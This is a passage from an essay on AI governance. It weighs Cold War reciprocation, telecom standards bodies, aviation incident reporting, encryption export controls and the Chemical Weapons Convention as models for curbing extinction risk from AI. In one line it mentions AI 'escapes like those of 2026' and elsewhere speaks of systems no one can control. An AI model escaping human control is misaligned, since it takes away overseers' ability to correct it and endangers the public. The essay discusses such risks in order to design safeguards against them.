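McNamara takes a middle position and suggests borrowing a lesser-known Cold War idea, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one country makes a modest concession without waiting for a treaty and keeps encouraging its rivals to reciprocate. In June 1963, for example, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either, and the test-ban treaty followed within two months. For AI, McNamara thinks the European Union is most likely to move first. That may be true, but the EU builds few frontier models, so its restraint would do little to reassure the United States or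 China about each other.

### Aviation, chemical weapons and standards bodies

Critics of the nuclear model usually suggest other models, of which standards bodies are the easiest to copy. Governments founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because messages had to cross borders, and its successor, the International Telecommunication Union, still revises the rules for radio at regular conferences. Afina and Lewis think this approach would suit a technology that changes quickly. But countries follow radio standards mostly because everyone gains from avoiding interference. If a standard barred a company from training its best model, the company would have a strong reason to cheat.

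Countries share aviation safety rules and routinely investigate accidents. A country can also refuse to admit airlines that don't meet international standards, which gives other governments a reason to enforce those standards. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* suggests reporting serious AI incidents within about 72 hours, and says that aviation, nuclear power and public health set up such reporting without waiting for treaties. This is only partly right, since governments agreed a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl. Incident reports would help with escapes like those of 2026. But aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, which would be impossible after an extinction.

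Encryption is more of a warning, because open-weight models can spread much as encryption software did. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software for years, then largely gave up around 2000, after the software had spread anyway. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, includes encryption among four technologies whose history might help, and emphasises the difference between governing physical and non-physical things.

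The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the most useful alternative precedent for extinction risk from AI, because it deals with a general-purpose technology that private companies control. It restricts particular chemicals rather than chemistry as a whole, and inspectors visit civilian plants that make or use those chemicals. Nearly every country has joined, although Syria used chemical weapons after doing so. An AI treaty could similarly restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest of the industry alone. Deciding what to restrict would be harder, though, because AI researchers can't yet say which training run would produce a system that no one can control, while chemists know which substances are deadly.
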